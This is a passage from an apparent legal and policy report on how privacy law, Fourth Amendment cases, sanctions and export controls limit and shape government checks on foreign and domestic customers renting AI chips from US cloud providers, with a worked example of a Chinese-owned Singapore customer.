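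A new regulator therefore looks unlikely before 2029 unless a serious accident increases support for one. Chip export controls have better prospects, since the National Law Review counts them among the bipartisan measures most likely to pass. If the Remote Access Security Act lapses, its sponsors could reintroduce it with a clause requiring American providers to identify their customers. That bill would give the power to BIS.

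## Legal limits on government access to cloud customer records

Privacy law will restrict what cloud providers can tell the lead agency about their customers, whichever agency Congress chooses. The restrictions depend partly on what the agency demands. It could require providers to collect and keep records, to hand over one customer's records when an investigator asks, or to report on customers routinely. Record-keeping raises few legal problems, and demands about a single customer follow long-established procedures. Routine reports are much harder to reconcile with existing law, but without them the government is unlikely to notice that a customer has split an order between providers.

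The law also treats account details, usage logs and stored content differently. Account details include the customer's name, address and payment card. Usage logs record how many chips the customer ran, when, and how much traffic passed between them. Stored content is whatever the customer puts on the machines or makes there, such as training data, code and finished models. *Governing Through the Cloud* argues that, even without the content, providers can determine how much computing a job used and whether it was large-scale training, mostly from information they already have.

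### What the Stored Communications Act forbids

The Stored Communications Act (SCA) of 1986 protects customers of companies that carry messages and of "remote computing services", which sell the public computer storage or processing over a network. Renting out AI chips closely fits the second description. Bloomberg Law's *Uncertainty in the Cloud* notes that cloud companies can't always be sure which kind they are, but this rarely matters for account details and usage logs, because the same disclosure ban covers both. A provider that builds a data centre for a single tenant has a better chance of escaping the act, since it may not be selling to "the public".

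Section 2702 bars these companies from giving any government body a record about a customer, or the contents of the customer's files, unless an exception applies. A provider may disclose records if:

- the customer consents
- the government uses the legal process set out in section 2703
- the provider needs to protect its own rights or property
- it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury.

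There are a few other exceptions, including one for reports of child sexual abuse material. The property exception lets a provider tell the FBI about an intruder using a stolen card on its servers. It doesn't clearly let a provider report a paying customer just because the customer's owner is in Shenzhen.

Section 2703 covers demands about particular customers. The process depends on what the government wants.

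| Information | Usual process | What the government needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name, address, payment source, length and type of service, session times, network address | Subpoena | Relevance to an inquiry the agency has the power to conduct |
| Other records, such as detailed usage logs | Court order | Specific facts suggesting that the records matter to an ongoing criminal investigation |
| Training data, code and models | Warrant | Probable cause to expect evidence of a crime |

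The list of items available by subpoena was written for telephone and email accounts and doesn't mention a customer's owners. An export investigator who wants the Delaware company's ownership chart from its provider would therefore probably need a court order, even though the chart is a routine part of customer verification. There would also need to be a criminal investigation, which may not have started yet.

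The act's text allows the government to get some stored content with less than a warrant if it notifies the customer first, but in practice the government uses warrants. A federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that the Constitution protects emails held by a provider, and large technology companies have insisted on warrants for content since then. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, describes federal warrants to OpenAI and xAI for users' conversations with chatbots, and takes them as a sign that the government accepts the warrant requirement for AI companies too.

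### Why routine reports may need an act of Congress

The Commerce Department's 2024 draft rule would have made cloud providers report foreign customers who trained certain large AI models. Salgado and Litt (2024), in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem*, pointed out that the Act seemed to forbid providers from sending those reports. Salgado used to run Google's responses to law enforcement, and Litt was the top lawyer for the director of national intelligence, so the objection did not come only from privacy campaigners. The civil liberties group CDT (2024) and two software trade associations, SIIA (2024) and BSA, raised the same problem in their comments to Commerce.

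The argument that the Stored Communications Act (SCA) takes precedence over Commerce's regulation starts from the principle that neither a regulation nor an executive order can override a statute. Commerce relied on IEEPA, the emergency powers law, which is also a statute, but it is older and more general than the SCA, and courts usually let the later and more specific law prevail. Congress has also written exceptions into the SCA for other emergencies but chose not to include one for emergencies that the president declares.

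Commerce could reply that IEEPA is specific on this point, since it expressly lets the president demand reports on foreign transactions. That argument is reasonable, but Commerce didn't make it in the draft rule, which Salgado and Litt say never mentioned the conflict. No court has settled the question, because Commerce never finished the rule. A provider that guessed wrong could face customer lawsuits. The SCA protects companies that rely in good faith on a court order or a statute, but it doesn't clearly protect reliance on a regulation.

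The rest of the 2024 draft carries less legal risk. A provider doesn't disclose anything by keeping a customer's name in its own files, and a yearly total of foreign accounts probably isn't a record about any particular customer. But the draft also asked providers to explain each foreign account they couldn't verify, which they would have to do without revealing whose account it was.

#### Ways around the problem

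An agency could make providers add a contract clause in which anyone who rents chips consents to the reports. New York City tried something similar with people who rent out their homes through Airbnb. A judge might accept the clause, since customers agree to many other terms, but it's hard to call consent voluntary when the government requires every company to demand it. The clause would at least have to mention the government clearly. ZwillGen's *Fourth Circuit Clarifies Two Important Points for Providers* (2026) reports a ruling that users who let a provider scan their files keep their constitutional protection against government access to those files.

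An agency with subpoena powers could also send every provider a monthly subpoena for the names of its largest customers. This fits the wording of the Stored Communications Act better than a reporting rule does, but a court might treat the recurring subpoenas as a reporting rule.

The SCA's ban on sharing records, as opposed to content, covers only disclosure to government bodies, so the act already allows providers to compare customer lists through a private clearing house. The difficulty starts when the clearing house tells the government what it found. In 2016 a federal appeals court treated the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a private organisation that receives reports of child abuse images, as part of the government or its agent for constitutional purposes.

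The simplest workaround is to get the information from the customer. The SCA limits what a provider can disclose, but it doesn't stop Congress or an agency with the necessary powers from requiring AI developers to report their own training runs. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act to require such reports from the largest developers. However, this approach wouldn't expose front companies, because they would lie or not report.

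If the government wants providers to report front companies, Congress should amend the Stored Communications Act (SCA). It did this for child abuse images: one law requires platforms to report what they find, and the SCA contains an exception that allows those reports. An equally short exception for cloud providers could let them disclose only a customer's name, owners and total computing power above a set threshold.

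### How bank privacy law makes room for reports

Banks also have a privacy statute, the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978. It generally stops federal agencies from getting a customer's bank records without the customer's consent, a subpoena, a warrant or a formal written request. The customer usually gets notice and a chance to object.

Unlike the SCA, this act has a broad exception that lets banks hand over any information they must report under a federal statute or a rule issued under one. FinCEN can therefore require a new report by regulation, without asking Congress to change the privacy law, as long as the Bank Secrecy Act supports it. The privacy law also lets banks volunteer basic facts about a possible crime.

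The two statutes also protect different customers. The bank law covers only individuals and partnerships of up to five people, so it doesn't protect a Delaware company. The SCA protects any customer, including companies.

This creates a problem for treating cloud providers as financial institutions. Even if Treasury managed to bring them under the Bank Secrecy Act by regulation, the exception for bank reports would lift only the restrictions in the bank privacy law, and the SCA would still apply to a company that rents out computing power. Cloud providers would have a duty to report to FinCEN without the legal permission that lets banks do so.

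### The Fourth Amendment cases

Congress can amend the SCA but not, on its own, the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches and seizures. Six cases show roughly how far a verification scheme could go without violating it.

In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court held that the Bank Secrecy Act's record-keeping requirement was not a search, because the government couldn't see the records without using ordinary legal process. The Court also rejected the banks' objection to reporting cash transactions above $10,000. It didn't decide whether the reports violated customers' rights, because none of the customers who sued had shown that they had made such a transaction. Two justices in the majority warned that a significant extension of the reporting requirements would raise difficult constitutional questions.

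*United States v. Miller* (1976) removed most of the constitutional basis for customers to challenge government access to records that companies hold about them. Federal agents had used faulty subpoenas to get a suspect's cheques and deposit slips from his banks. The Supreme Court held that he had no constitutional right to object, because he had voluntarily given the information to the banks and taken the risk that they would pass it on. This reasoning is known as the third-party doctrine. Congress passed the Right to Financial Privacy Act two years later, largely in response.

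*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) was about the rights of the business that holds the records. Los Angeles required hotels to keep guest registers and show them to any police officer who asked, and an owner who refused could go to jail. The hotels didn't challenge the duty to keep the registers, and the Court struck down only the duty to hand them over on demand. The Court held that hotels must be able to ask a neutral decision-maker to review a demand before they are punished for refusing it. A subpoena that the hotel could challenge would have been enough.

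In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court limited the third-party doctrine. The FBI had used an SCA court order to get 127 days of phone location records for a man suspected of robbing electronics shops. The Court held that the FBI needed a warrant because the records revealed so much about his life and because nobody can carry a phone without creating them. Following the SCA therefore isn't always enough to satisfy the Constitution.

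*Airbnb v. City of New York* (2019) is the closest case to a routine cloud reporting requirement, although it is only a preliminary ruling by one trial judge. New York had ordered home-rental platforms to send it monthly data on almost all their local hosts, including names, addresses and the number of nights rented. The judge blocked the law before it took effect. He found that the platforms had their own privacy interest in the data, and that the city was probably violating it by demanding so much without suspicion of wrongdoing or a chance for the platforms to object first. The city settled in 2020 and accepted narrower, quarterly reports.

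The latest case is the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026. Police investigating the 2019 robbery of a Virginia credit union got a warrant requiring Google to search its location data for phones near the scene. Google named three users, one of whom was charged. The Court held that police had conducted a Fourth Amendment search by obtaining his location history, even though it covered only about two hours and he had turned on location tracking himself. It left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), six justices agreed that there had been a search, although Justice Gorsuch wanted to base that conclusion on property rights.

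*Chatrie* could matter for cloud computing because the Supreme Court compared location history to emails, photos and calendar entries, which users regard as their own even though Google stores them. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) predicts that courts will protect more cloud data on these grounds. But *Miller* is still good law, and even Justice Alito, who warned in dissent that the ruling could spread to Amazon purchase histories, thought the third-party doctrine still covered such records. The boundary is hard to defend because, as TeachPrivacy points out, bank accounts and telephones were also indispensable to daily life in the 1970s.

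*Shultz* and *Airbnb* both involved regular reports made without any suspicion, and the best way to reconcile them is by how many people the reports covered. Banks reported unusually large cash transactions, while New York sought data on nearly every host. A cloud report limited to the few customers with thousands of chips would be more like the bank reports, and one that covered every foreign student renting a server would be more like New York's law. In either case, the rule should let a provider challenge a demand before paying a fine.

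### A start-up that rents 5,000 chips

Suppose an American start-up rents 5,000 H100s in Virginia for 90 days to train a model that reads medical scans. It has no foreign owners, and nobody suspects it of a crime.

The government could fairly easily get the start-up's name with an administrative subpoena, which would satisfy the SCA. Under *Miller*, the start-up would have little constitutional ground to object. But a statute must authorize the subpoena, and the inquiry must fall within the agency's powers. BIS could issue one if it suspected an illegal export, but not merely to learn who is training large models.

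If the agency doesn't know which company to ask about, it could demand the names of all customers with at least 5,000 chips, much as the police asked Google for every phone near the credit union. In 2024 a federal appeals court rejected a location warrant of that kind because Google had to search the accounts of 592 million people. A list of a provider's largest customers is far less intrusive, and the provider's sales staff probably have one already. A judge would probably allow the demand if the agency had a good reason for it.

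The law is less clear on records of the start-up's 10.8 million chip-hours. The SCA lets the government subpoena session times and the type of service, and an official could argue that a bill for 5,000 H100s over 90 days falls into those categories. Minute-by-minute logs of chip use and network traffic go well beyond them and would require a court order, which the government couldn't get without a criminal investigation. Since the start-up is doing nothing illegal, the provider couldn't lawfully be forced to hand over the logs, and it generally couldn't volunteer them without the start-up's consent.

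The Constitution is less of an obstacle here than the SCA. In *Compute Monitoring*, Lu (2025) concludes that the Fourth Amendment probably doesn't protect usage figures that providers collect for their own business. She wrote before *Chatrie*, but her conclusion still seems right, because a customer doesn't use a provider's billing logs as a private journal. If Congress amended the SCA to allow reports of names and chip-hours above a high threshold, courts would probably uphold the reporting.

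Lu also looks at the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak. She thinks providers could be made to report plain facts, such as the number of chips a customer used. A rule requiring providers to judge whether a customer's model could help hackers, as in the 2024 draft, would be more vulnerable to a legal challenge because they would have to give an opinion.

The government should, however, expect to need a warrant for training data such as the medical scans. The scans are the start-up's own files, much like the documents and photographs in *Chatrie*, and they contain other people's private information. Asking for only a few scans wouldn't remove the need for a warrant. A warrant requires probable cause, so the government can't get the scans from the provider while it has no grounds to suspect the start-up.

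An agency couldn't avoid this rule by ordering the provider to inspect the data. Courts have generally let platforms search their own systems for child abuse images without a warrant, because the platforms choose to do so for business reasons. Lu warns that a provider that searches customers' files only because the government told it to could become the government's agent, and would then need a warrant too. The provider may also be unable to read the files, because the big cloud providers let customers hold their own encryption keys and offer "confidential computing", which hides data from the provider even while it is being processed.

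### Customers abroad

Foreign customers have much weaker constitutional protection. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), American agents searched a Mexican suspect's homes in Mexico without a warrant. The Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment didn't protect the property, because the suspect had no significant voluntary connection to the United States. In 2020 the Court added that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the Constitution.

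A Singapore company that rents chips in Virginia could argue that its data, unlike the houses in Mexico, is in the United States. That argument would probably fail, because federal appeals courts have allowed section 702 surveillance of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, even when the collection happens in the United States.

A scheme limited to foreign customers therefore avoids most, but not all, of the customers' constitutional objections. The Delaware company is an American company with its own rights, whoever owns it. The provider is too, and it could use *Patel* and *Airbnb* to challenge a demand for its records even if every customer in them were foreign.

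The SCA also makes no exception for foreigners. In *Suzlon Energy v. Microsoft* (2011), an Indian company sought emails that Microsoft stored in the United States, from the Hotmail account of an Indian citizen imprisoned in Australia. A federal appeals court held that the act protected him because it covers "any person". That was a private lawsuit over content, but the ban on giving customer records to the government isn't limited to Americans either. Commerce probably reduced its constitutional risk by confining the 2024 draft to foreign customers, but that didn't solve its SCA problem.

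### What each agency could demand

These limits apply to every candidate, but some have more useful powers to work with than others.

BIS can subpoena records and inspect company books when it enforces export controls, and its statute shields licence applications and investigation files from public records requests. These powers help little with domestic customers, because there may be no export to investigate. The Remote Access Security Act would widen BIS's authority over foreign customers, but requiring American providers to send routine reports would still conflict with the SCA unless Congress added an exception.

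FinCEN can require reports and issue summonses to enforce the Bank Secrecy Act, but neither power is much use against a company the act doesn't cover. The act's secrecy rules mainly keep reports from the public and from the people named in them. Hundreds of agencies can search FinCEN's database of reports, and a start-up might worry more about those agencies seeing its information than about a journalist seeing it.

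CISA can subpoena details that identify the owners of vulnerable systems, a power Congress wrote to fit the Stored Communications Act (SCA). It can ask for names, addresses, network addresses and the type of service, but not session times or payment details, and each subpoena can cover no more than 20 systems. Congress also specified that the 2022 incident-reporting law doesn't require or permit disclosures the SCA forbids. CISA would need a new statute to collect reports on large customers.

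CAISI has no subpoena power, but it could study totals that don't identify anyone or information that customers volunteer. An agency that lawfully received a provider's reports could also share them with CAISI's engineers, if its own confidentiality rules allowed it.

The Stored Communications Act would constrain a review committee least, because the customer would normally file its own papers and could consent to the provider's disclosures. CFIUS can also issue subpoenas for deals it has authority to review, and is bound by a strict confidentiality statute. Team Telecom relies mostly on applicants answering its questions because they want a licence.

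A new regulator would have no inherited powers, but Congress could write the SCA exception, the subpoena power and the limits on sharing into its founding law. Congress could do the same for BIS in a few pages of legislation. The 2024 Senate bill for an AI safety office had no express SCA exception, but it would have given providers a statutory duty to report dangerous foreign customers. A court would probably have read that later, more specific duty as overriding the SCA, though an express exception would have removed the uncertainty for providers.

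## One foreign customer under the existing federal rules

A Singapore company wants to rent 800 H100s for a year to train a customer-service model. A private technology group in Shenzhen owns 55 percent of it, and its Singaporean founders own the rest. None of them is on a government list. At two dollars per chip-hour, the contract is worth about $14 million.

The chips come to about 12.7 million TPP, just over BIS's threshold of 12 million for data centres abroad. The company first asks an American provider for space in its Malaysian data centre, which has 10,000 H100s and no other tenants from restricted countries. Then it asks the same provider for the same chips in Virginia.

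### The order in Malaysia

Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) enforces sanctions that bar the provider from dealing with anyone on OFAC's blocked list, or with an unlisted company if blocked people together own at least 50 percent of it. OFAC doesn't prescribe a check, but it can penalise an honest mistake, so the provider has good reason to ask who owns the customer. If the provider holds a blocked customer's prepayment, it must freeze the money instead of refunding it, and tell OFAC within ten business days.

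The Singapore company passes. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) notes that no comprehensive sanctions forbid Chinese customers from using data centres. Treasury keeps a separate list of companies it links to the Chinese military, but that list only stops Americans from trading their securities, so a provider could still rent chips to a company on it.

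US sanctions apply to American companies and their overseas branches. If a separately incorporated Malaysian subsidiary runs the data centre, most sanctions programmes don't apply to it directly, although those on Cuba and Iran do. Its American parent still can't help it with a deal that the parent couldn't legally do itself.

The export regulations apply no matter who runs the site. The customer's parent is in Shenzhen and 800 chips exceed the threshold, so section 744.24 requires a licence. If the chips are already installed, the provider has to apply for it. Every tenant with a parent in the restricted countries counts toward the threshold, so the provider must also keep track of who owns its other tenants.

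Under BIS's older guidance, which uses a different measure, chip suppliers should look more closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, according to Morgan Lewis. In Nvidia's standard servers, 10,000 H100s can draw almost 13 megawatts, so this site deserves extra scrutiny regardless of who rents there. The Singapore company's 800 chips would draw about one megawatt.

If the provider buys new chips for the site, the supplier has to include them in its monthly report to BIS. According to The National Law Review, the report must identify "any additional end users". It isn't clear whether a company that only rents the chips counts as an end user, so BIS might not learn the Singapore company's name this way.

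A mistake could also limit the provider's use of the chips. Morgan Lewis describes General Prohibition 10, which forbids anyone to use, lend or service an exported item while knowing that a violation has occurred in connection with it. If the provider discovers in June that it should have had a licence in January, it may need BIS's permission to keep using those chips for anyone, even after cutting off the customer. BIS handles civil penalties and the Justice Department prosecutes wilful violations, often at the same time, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*.

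The Justice Department also runs a data security program, in force since April 2025, to keep Americans' sensitive data away from China and five other countries. The Singapore company is a "covered person" under the program because a Chinese company owns at least half of it. This matters little if the Singapore company trains only on its own data. But many cloud providers also sell datasets through online marketplaces, and the program would forbid the provider to sell the company health records on more than 10,000 Americans. If the provider rejected an offer to buy such data, it would have to tell the Justice Department within 14 days. The provider could still hire the company to process the records if the provider followed security requirements written by CISA.

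The program covers what American companies knew or reasonably should have known they were doing. The provider should therefore check what American data it is giving the customer, but the program doesn't generally require it to search the customer's own files.

Several other federal rules sound relevant but don't ask who the customer is:

- Commerce's supply-chain powers let it block technology supplied by companies under a foreign adversary's influence. It used them in 2024 to ban Kaspersky's antivirus software. Here the Chinese-owned company is the buyer.
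- FedRAMP, the federal cloud security programme, authorises cloud services that federal agencies want to use. Its assessors test whether a provider keeps its customers' data separate, and have no say over who the other customers are.
- The 2022 incident-reporting law, once CISA's rule takes effect, will cover attacks on the provider.
- The Federal Communications Commission licenses international phone carriers and undersea cables that land in the United States. A provider doesn't need its permission to rent out chips.

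### The same order in Virginia

OFAC's rules and the data security program also apply in Virginia, and in this case no foreign subsidiary complicates them. The export check doesn't apply, because the November rule covers only data centres abroad. The provider can rent the Singapore company 800 or 8,000 H100s without getting a licence or telling BIS. It would still have to stop if it knew the work was for weapons of mass destruction or Chinese military intelligence.

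The customer can then take its finished model home. President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule would have required a licence to export some trained models, but the November rule removed that control, as Holland & Knight note. The old control wouldn't have covered this customer's model, because it applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and 800 H100s running at 40 percent of their 16-bit speed perform about 10^25 in a year.

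Commerce's unfinished 2024 rule has the opposite gap, since it would have applied in Virginia but perhaps not to a Malaysian subsidiary.

| Rules | Enforced by | Malaysia | Virginia | Whom the provider must tell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sanctions | OFAC; Justice for crimes | Check for blocked owners | Same | OFAC, if it blocks or rejects a deal |
| Export regulations | BIS; Justice for crimes | Check ownership and total TPP; licence needed | No licence for ordinary commercial work | BIS, for the Malaysian licence |
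| Data security program | Justice | Check what American data the customer would get | Same | Justice, if it rejects a prohibited data sale |
| Supply-chain powers | Commerce | No customer check | No customer check | Nobody, for this order |
| Incident reporting | CISA | No customer check | No customer check | CISA, after a covered attack once the rule applies |
| FedRAMP | The General Services Administration and agencies that buy the service | No customer check | No customer check | CISA and affected agencies, after an incident in an authorised service |
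| Communications licensing | FCC | No customer check | No customer check | Nobody, for this order |

The provider can avoid a licence application that could fail by moving the order from Malaysia to Virginia, and the Shenzhen group would still get the same computing power.

### Reading one ownership chart three times

In Malaysia, the provider needs only one ownership chart, but its lawyers must check it for blocked owners, a parent company in a restricted country and, if American data is involved, covered persons. The provider must keep sanctions and data security records for ten years and export records for five. Before delivering more chips, the chip supplier will want to know how the provider checked its tenants, and the provider's bank may ask about a large new payment from abroad.

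The duplication is annoying but affordable for a $14 million contract. A few hours of a lawyer's time would cost far more relative to the sale if the customer wanted one server for a weekend. Duplication is therefore a better argument against checking small customers than against checking this one.

Reading the chart repeatedly also doesn't make it more accurate. If the customer leaves its Shenzhen owner off the chart, the provider can wrongly pass the customer under all three sets of rules.

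### How Chinese is the customer?

The rules give conflicting results if the Shenzhen group owns 45 percent of the company instead of 55 and appoints most of its directors, or if it owns 10 percent and has no say in how the company is run. The table applies OFAC's test as if the group were on the blocked list.

| Test | 55 percent | 45 percent and most of the board | 10 percent and no control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
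| OFAC's 50 percent rule | Blocked | Not automatically blocked | Not automatically blocked |
| Justice's data security program | Covered | Not automatically covered | Not automatically covered |
| BIS's licence test (headquarters of the ultimate parent) | Counts | Probably counts | Doesn't count |
| BIS's customer checks (any ownership or control) | Needs scrutiny | Needs scrutiny | Needs scrutiny |
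| Commerce's supply-chain definition | Counts | Counts | Probably doesn't count |

The agencies' tests give different results in the middle column, because control through the board counts for Commerce but not under the ownership tests at OFAC and Justice. Lawyers also describe BIS's licence test differently. Jones Day write that it covers companies "owned or controlled by" people in the restricted countries, while Holland & Knight describe a narrower test based on where the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. Holland & Knight add that BIS's note on customer checks seems to extend "ultimate parent" to include control.

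The agencies also use different lists of countries. The November rule covers Macau and 22 arms-embargoed countries. According to Morrison Foerster, the conditions that BIS attached in January 2026 to licences for selling certain chips to China restrict remote access by users from only eight places. The Justice Department's program covers six countries. A Singapore company with an Iraqi parent would be covered by the November rule but not by either of the others.

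The effects of a government listing would also depend on which agency made it. If OFAC blocked the Shenzhen group, its 55 percent-owned subsidiary would be blocked the same day, and the provider would have to cut the subsidiary off at both sites. If Commerce put the group on the Entity List instead, the subsidiary wouldn't automatically face the list's restrictions.

BIS's suspended affiliates rule, with its 50 percent test, would change that for exports. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) explains that the rule would add together the stakes of owners on the Entity List, BIS's military end-user list and part of OFAC's blocked list. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension through 10 January 2027. That date matches the extended trade truce with China, under which Beijing suspended its limits on rare earth exports,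 according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). The firm advises exporters to prepare anyway, since BIS can bring the rule back without further notice. Even if BIS does, the rule wouldn't stop an American provider from renting chips in Virginia to the subsidiary.

Some of these differences are sensible. OFAC's test has to work for millions of payments, so a fixed 50 percent threshold makes sense even if it misses a few cases. BIS deals with a small number of very large chip orders, so it can ask about control. It is harder to see why BIS needed two different country lists for remote users within one year.

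### Is overlap worth having?

In *Overlapping and Underlapping Jurisdiction in Administrative Law* (2007), law professor Jacob Gersen distinguishes overlapping jurisdiction, where several agencies have power over the same activity, from "underlapping" jurisdiction, where the law leaves part of it to no agency. He treats both as arrangements Congress may choose deliberately, for example to make agencies compete. The Singapore company faces both. In Malaysia, several agencies care about who owns it, but in Virginia none of them checks for a Chinese parent as such.

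Critics of overlapping agency authority argue that agencies duplicate each other's work, companies get conflicting instructions, and each agency can blame another when something goes wrong. Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi accept much of this in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012), but they prefer coordination to having Congress merge the agencies, because merging them is politically difficult and can throw away useful expertise. They would make agencies consult each other, sign agreements and write joint rules, with the White House pushing them to do it.

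The political scientist Martin Landau made the classic case for overlapping agencies in 1969, comparing them to the backup systems in an aircraft. If two independent checks each miss 30 percent of front companies, only 9 percent get past both. But two checks also produce more false alarms. If each wrongly flags one honest customer in a hundred, together they flag almost two.

This reasoning depends on the two checks being independent. If BIS and OFAC read the same false ownership chart, their reviews are closer to one check than two. In Michael Ting's 2003 model of duplicate agencies, each agency may also put in less effort because it expects the other to catch the mistake.

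Overlapping checks are more useful when the checkers see different information. Morrison Foerster describes charges against four people who allegedly bought AI chips for China through a Florida company, Janford Realtor. They allegedly used fake contracts to make it look as if the chips were for customers in Malaysia and Thailand. A supplier might well have believed the contracts, but a bank could see almost $4 million arriving from China. In another case, a California company allegedly took payments from firms that weren't on its shipping documents, and it had failed a BIS inspection in Singapore.

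Overlap between agencies can also limit capture, because an industry that has won over one agency still has to deal with another. The Megaspeed dispute gives this argument some support, since Commerce listed the company ten days after Treasury complained publicly. But Commerce had already been investigating for about two years, so rivalry between the departments did not bring quick action.

For cloud customers, the government would do better to keep separate sources of information but use a single form. OFAC, BIS and a bank may each know something different about the Shenzhen group, but asking the provider to describe the group in three formats adds no new information.

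### What happened when the government tried to harmonise cybersecurity rules

The federal government has spent years trying to fix a similar problem in cybersecurity. In 2020 GAO compared the security requirements that four federal agencies imposed on states that used their data. Depending on the agency, between 49 and 79 percent of the requirements had settings that conflicted with another agency's, such as how many failed logins should lock an account. The agencies were protecting similar data and mostly started from the same NIST guidance, so a common standard doesn't prevent conflicts if each agency can choose its own settings.

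Incident reporting is also fragmented. The Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal reporting requirements in force in 2023, run by 22 agencies. The department recommended a model definition of a reportable incident, a model deadline and a common form, and suggested studying a single reporting portal. It also asked Congress to remove legal obstacles, because some agencies would need new powers to adopt the model.

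The Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, asked companies about overlapping rules the same year. Many answered that compliance was taking time away from security. Banking groups reported that some chief security officers spent 30 to 50 percent of their time on compliance. Regulated companies have an interest in exaggerating such complaints, and neither exercise counted how many attacks a second regulator had caught. The complaints are good evidence that overlap is a burden, but they don't establish whether that burden outweighs the benefit of a second regulator.

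A bipartisan Senate bill in 2024 would have set up a committee to harmonise the rules, but that Congress ended without passing it.

### Five remedies, applied to the 800 chips

| Remedy | Malaysia | Virginia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A lead agency named in statute | One agency settles conflicting instructions | No new check unless the statute also creates one |
| A memorandum of understanding | Agencies share findings and agree who contacts the provider | Agencies share what they already know |
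| A single reporting portal | One place for licence applications and sanctions reports | Almost nothing to put in it |
| One shared definition | The provider gets one answer about the 45 percent owner | Same answer for sanctions and data, still no export check |
| Accepting another agency's check | The provider proves ownership once | No BIS check to accept |

None of the five closes the Virginia gap on its own. Congress could close it by naming a lead agency, but only if it also gave that agency power over chips in the United States. Commerce could close part of it sooner by finishing the 2024 rule, which would require the provider to find out about the Shenzhen group.

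A memorandum of understanding is the quickest remedy, because BIS, OFAC and the Justice Department could sign one without anyone else's approval. For instance, it could commit OFAC to search its files within five days of BIS receiving the Malaysian licence application. But a memorandum can't give an agency powers that Congress hasn't given it, and Freeman and Rossi note that courts generally won't enforce one. Even so, if OFAC took five months, the provider could only wait.

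A single portal would be of little use here, because the Singapore company's order produces one licence application in Malaysia and, if all goes well, no reports in Virginia. A portal helps a hospital that has to report one attack to several agencies within days. It would become worthwhile here only if Congress required regular reports on large customers, and the Stored Communications Act is an obstacle to such reports.

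It would be better for the agencies to share an ownership form than a definition of ownership. The form could list every owner above 10 percent and anyone who can appoint directors, and each agency could apply its own test to it. A shared definition would save lawyers the most time, but it is hard to choose one. With a 50 percent threshold, every agency would miss an owner who holds 45 percent and controls most of the board. If they all counted any Chinese ownership, OFAC would end up blocking companies because of tiny shareholdings.

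FedRAMP is the best precedent for one agency accepting another's check. A 2022 law requires federal agencies to presume that a cloud service's existing security assessment is adequate for their own use. Agencies haven't always followed such arrangements. In 2019, before the presumption became law, GAO found that 15 of the 24 agencies it surveyed sometimes used cloud services that hadn't been authorized through FedRAMP.

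BIS could verify the Singapore company's ownership chart during licensing, and OFAC and the Justice Department could accept the result. OFAC would have to promise not to penalise a provider that relied on it in good faith. Otherwise, the provider's lawyers would repeat the check. The other two agencies would also inherit any errors BIS made, so each would need the right to reopen the check if it learned something new about Shenzhen.
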